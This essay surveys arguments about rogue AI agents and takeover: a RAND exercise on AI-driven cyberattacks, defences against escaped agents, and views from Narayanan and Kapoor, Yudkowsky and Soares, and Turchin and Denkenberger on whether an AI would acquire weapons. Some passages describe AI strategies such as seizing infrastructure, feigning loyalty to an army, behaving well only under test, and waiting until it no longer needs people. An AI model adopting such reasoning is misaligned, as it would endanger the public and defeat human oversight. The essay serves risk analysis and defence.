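RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which planners in the United States played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the agents controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. One of the main lessons was that the government would need to find out who or what was responsible before it could shape an international response. If it wrongly blamed a rival country and retaliated, the agents could start a war without firing a weapon.

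### Three defences

Dubber and Lazar first recommend stopping these agents from spreading to other users. Governments should not give them to criminal or militant groups acting on their behalf, which may lack the skill to control them. Researchers should also consider the risks before publishing models or code that could help someone build one. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon used them. An AI agent could spread the same way after a single leak.

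They also want better tools for finding and disabling an escaped agent. Most security software works by matching programs against known ones, which is little help against an agent that keeps changing. Defenders could instead look for unusual behaviour in the networks that run power stations and waterworks. They could also lure an agent onto isolated computers where researchers could study it, or feed it false data to make it less effective. The defenders might still lose, because a capable agent could learn to recognize the traps.

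The remaining defence is to make infrastructure less dependent on networks. Operators can separate the systems for water and power, keep important records offline, and make sure people can run essential equipment by hand. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually. Of the three defences, this one depends least on predicting what an agent will do. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that security experts have recommended such measures for years, and that operators often neglect them because of the cost.

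Dubber and Lazar do not think an international ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state cannot prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons exploit. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. That seems less likely, since governments banned biological weapons in the 1970s and still pay for vaccines and disease surveillance. A ban could at least discourage the open testing and sale of these agents, even if some states broke it.

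### Would anyone have to hand over the weapons?

An AI agent that hacks into a power station gains a way to kill people that nobody meant to give it. People who disagree about the danger of armed AI often disagree about how much capacity to kill an AI could acquire this way.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. An AI may be very good at making plans but unable to carry them out unless people give it money, access or control of machines. They expect organizations to try a system on less important decisions first, where one that misunderstood its instructions would fail long before anyone trusted it with something critical. On this view, deciding what to connect to an AI is one of the most important safety measures.

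The argument is convincing for many businesses, which lose money when a system makes mistakes. It is weaker for armies, and Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. The Pentagon's AI strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment, so an army may hand over power to a system before it has been shown to be reliable. Trials are also a poor safeguard against a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

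People can also give an AI power without knowing it. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from becoming AI-controlled adversaries. A company that buys a thousand delivery robots doesn't decide to arm an AI, but anyone who controls the software updates, including an AI, can control the robots. People would need to protect every such channel, as well as the weapons, to keep power from an AI.

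Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that withholding weapons would not save anyone from a sufficiently capable AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that it would find its own means, probably including some that people have not thought of, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves. They expect such an AI to persuade or pay people to do physical work until it has machines of its own. Even if the AI hated no one, people could die as a result of how it used the planet's resources.

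Chess is a good example of why not knowing how an opponent would beat you doesn't protect you, but both players start with equal pieces. A program that started with only its king could not win, however well it played. An AI on a few computers that its developers watch closely might be in a similar position, while one with millions of users, a bank account and access to factories would start with much more. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about an AI far more capable than any that exists, but we cannot tell from their argument how capable it would have to be to overcome a particular set of restrictions.

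The 2026 incidents support part of each position. Agents obtained access that nobody had granted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But they started with tools and, in some cases, internet access that testers had given them by mistake, and Hugging Face shut them out. Restrictions on an AI's power can therefore work, but people make mistakes when setting them up.

### Would an AI want an army?

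*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, focuses more on whether an AI would seek weapons than on whether people would supply them. It argues that military power is an instrumental goal for an AI with very large or lasting aims, because people and other AI systems could get in its way. It adds that even an AI built to help everyone on Earth would need to protect people from rival systems.

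Turchin and Denkenberger list several opponents that such an AI might face. Its creators could switch it off, governments could destroy it, and other developers could build a competitor. If 1,000 teams each built a general AI at a random moment in the same year, the average gap between one success and the next would be less than nine hours. An AI with so little time before a rival appeared might prefer to attack early. They acknowledge that most AI teams are not trying to build a general system, so the real gap could be much longer.

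Turchin and Denkenberger's conclusion depends on their broad definition of a weapon, which is anything that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation. A cyberattack or a campaign of false news would qualify. By that definition, a determined AI would very probably acquire weapons of some kind, though not necessarily by building tanks. They cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thought an AI would avoid building its own military infrastructure because people would notice. He expected it to seize existing nuclear weapons or make a small weapon, perhaps a biological one.

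The argument also applies much better to an AI with unlimited aims than to one with an ordinary task. An agent that has to guard a bridge until dawn has no use for world domination. But an agent with a modest task and control of missiles could still start a war by mistake, so Turchin and Denkenberger are too optimistic when they suggest that an AI without the aim of world domination would probably have little effect on global events.

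They predict that a military project that cooperates with people will have an early advantage, and that AI built for national defence will develop faster than other AI. If both predictions are right, an AI that wanted weapons might get them most easily by being useful to an army. Its commanders would be eager to provide them, so it would not need to steal them, and nobody could tell from its good service whether it was loyal or waiting to turn against them.

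### How long could an AI last without people?

An AI that killed everyone would soon need to replace the workers who keep its computers supplied with electricity. People operate the power stations, repair the lines and deliver the fuel. Emergency generators at a data centre often have enough diesel for only a day or a few days. According to the RAND study, as quoted by The Sociable, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

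Robots could not yet take over people's work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, but most stand in one place, repeat a few movements and rely on people for maintenance. To survive for decades, an AI would also need new computer chips, which come from some of the world's most complicated factories. Those factories need machines, chemicals and spare parts from suppliers in many countries, so the AI would have to replace most of an industrial economy.

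This dependence gives an AI trying to survive a strong reason not to cause human extinction now. If it cannot repair a transformer, for example, it gains a great deal from keeping electricians alive. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a similar result from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model predicts that rational agents will trade and cooperate only while they gain more that way than by taking resources by force.

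An AI that depended on people to keep it running would not need all eight billion of them. A few million workers might be enough to keep some power stations and data centres running, so the AI's dependence would protect humanity from extinction much better than it would protect most individuals. The workers could also refuse to help, but only if they knew what they were helping and could resist threats or payment.

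The protection disappears if the AI is not trying to preserve itself or does not foresee the danger to itself. A cyber dead hand that shut down a country's electricity might do what its makers asked even if it cut off its own computers too. An agent with a short task might not plan far enough ahead to foresee that it would destroy its own power supply. Either could cause a catastrophe, but it probably would not kill everyone, because it would stop working while many people were still alive.

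An AI with a lasting aim might instead wait until it depended less on people. Companies are already trying to automate mines, factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, and each success would reduce that dependence. The need for human maintainers, which RAND says an AI would have to overcome, is therefore a much stronger safeguard today than it would be in an economy run mostly by robots.
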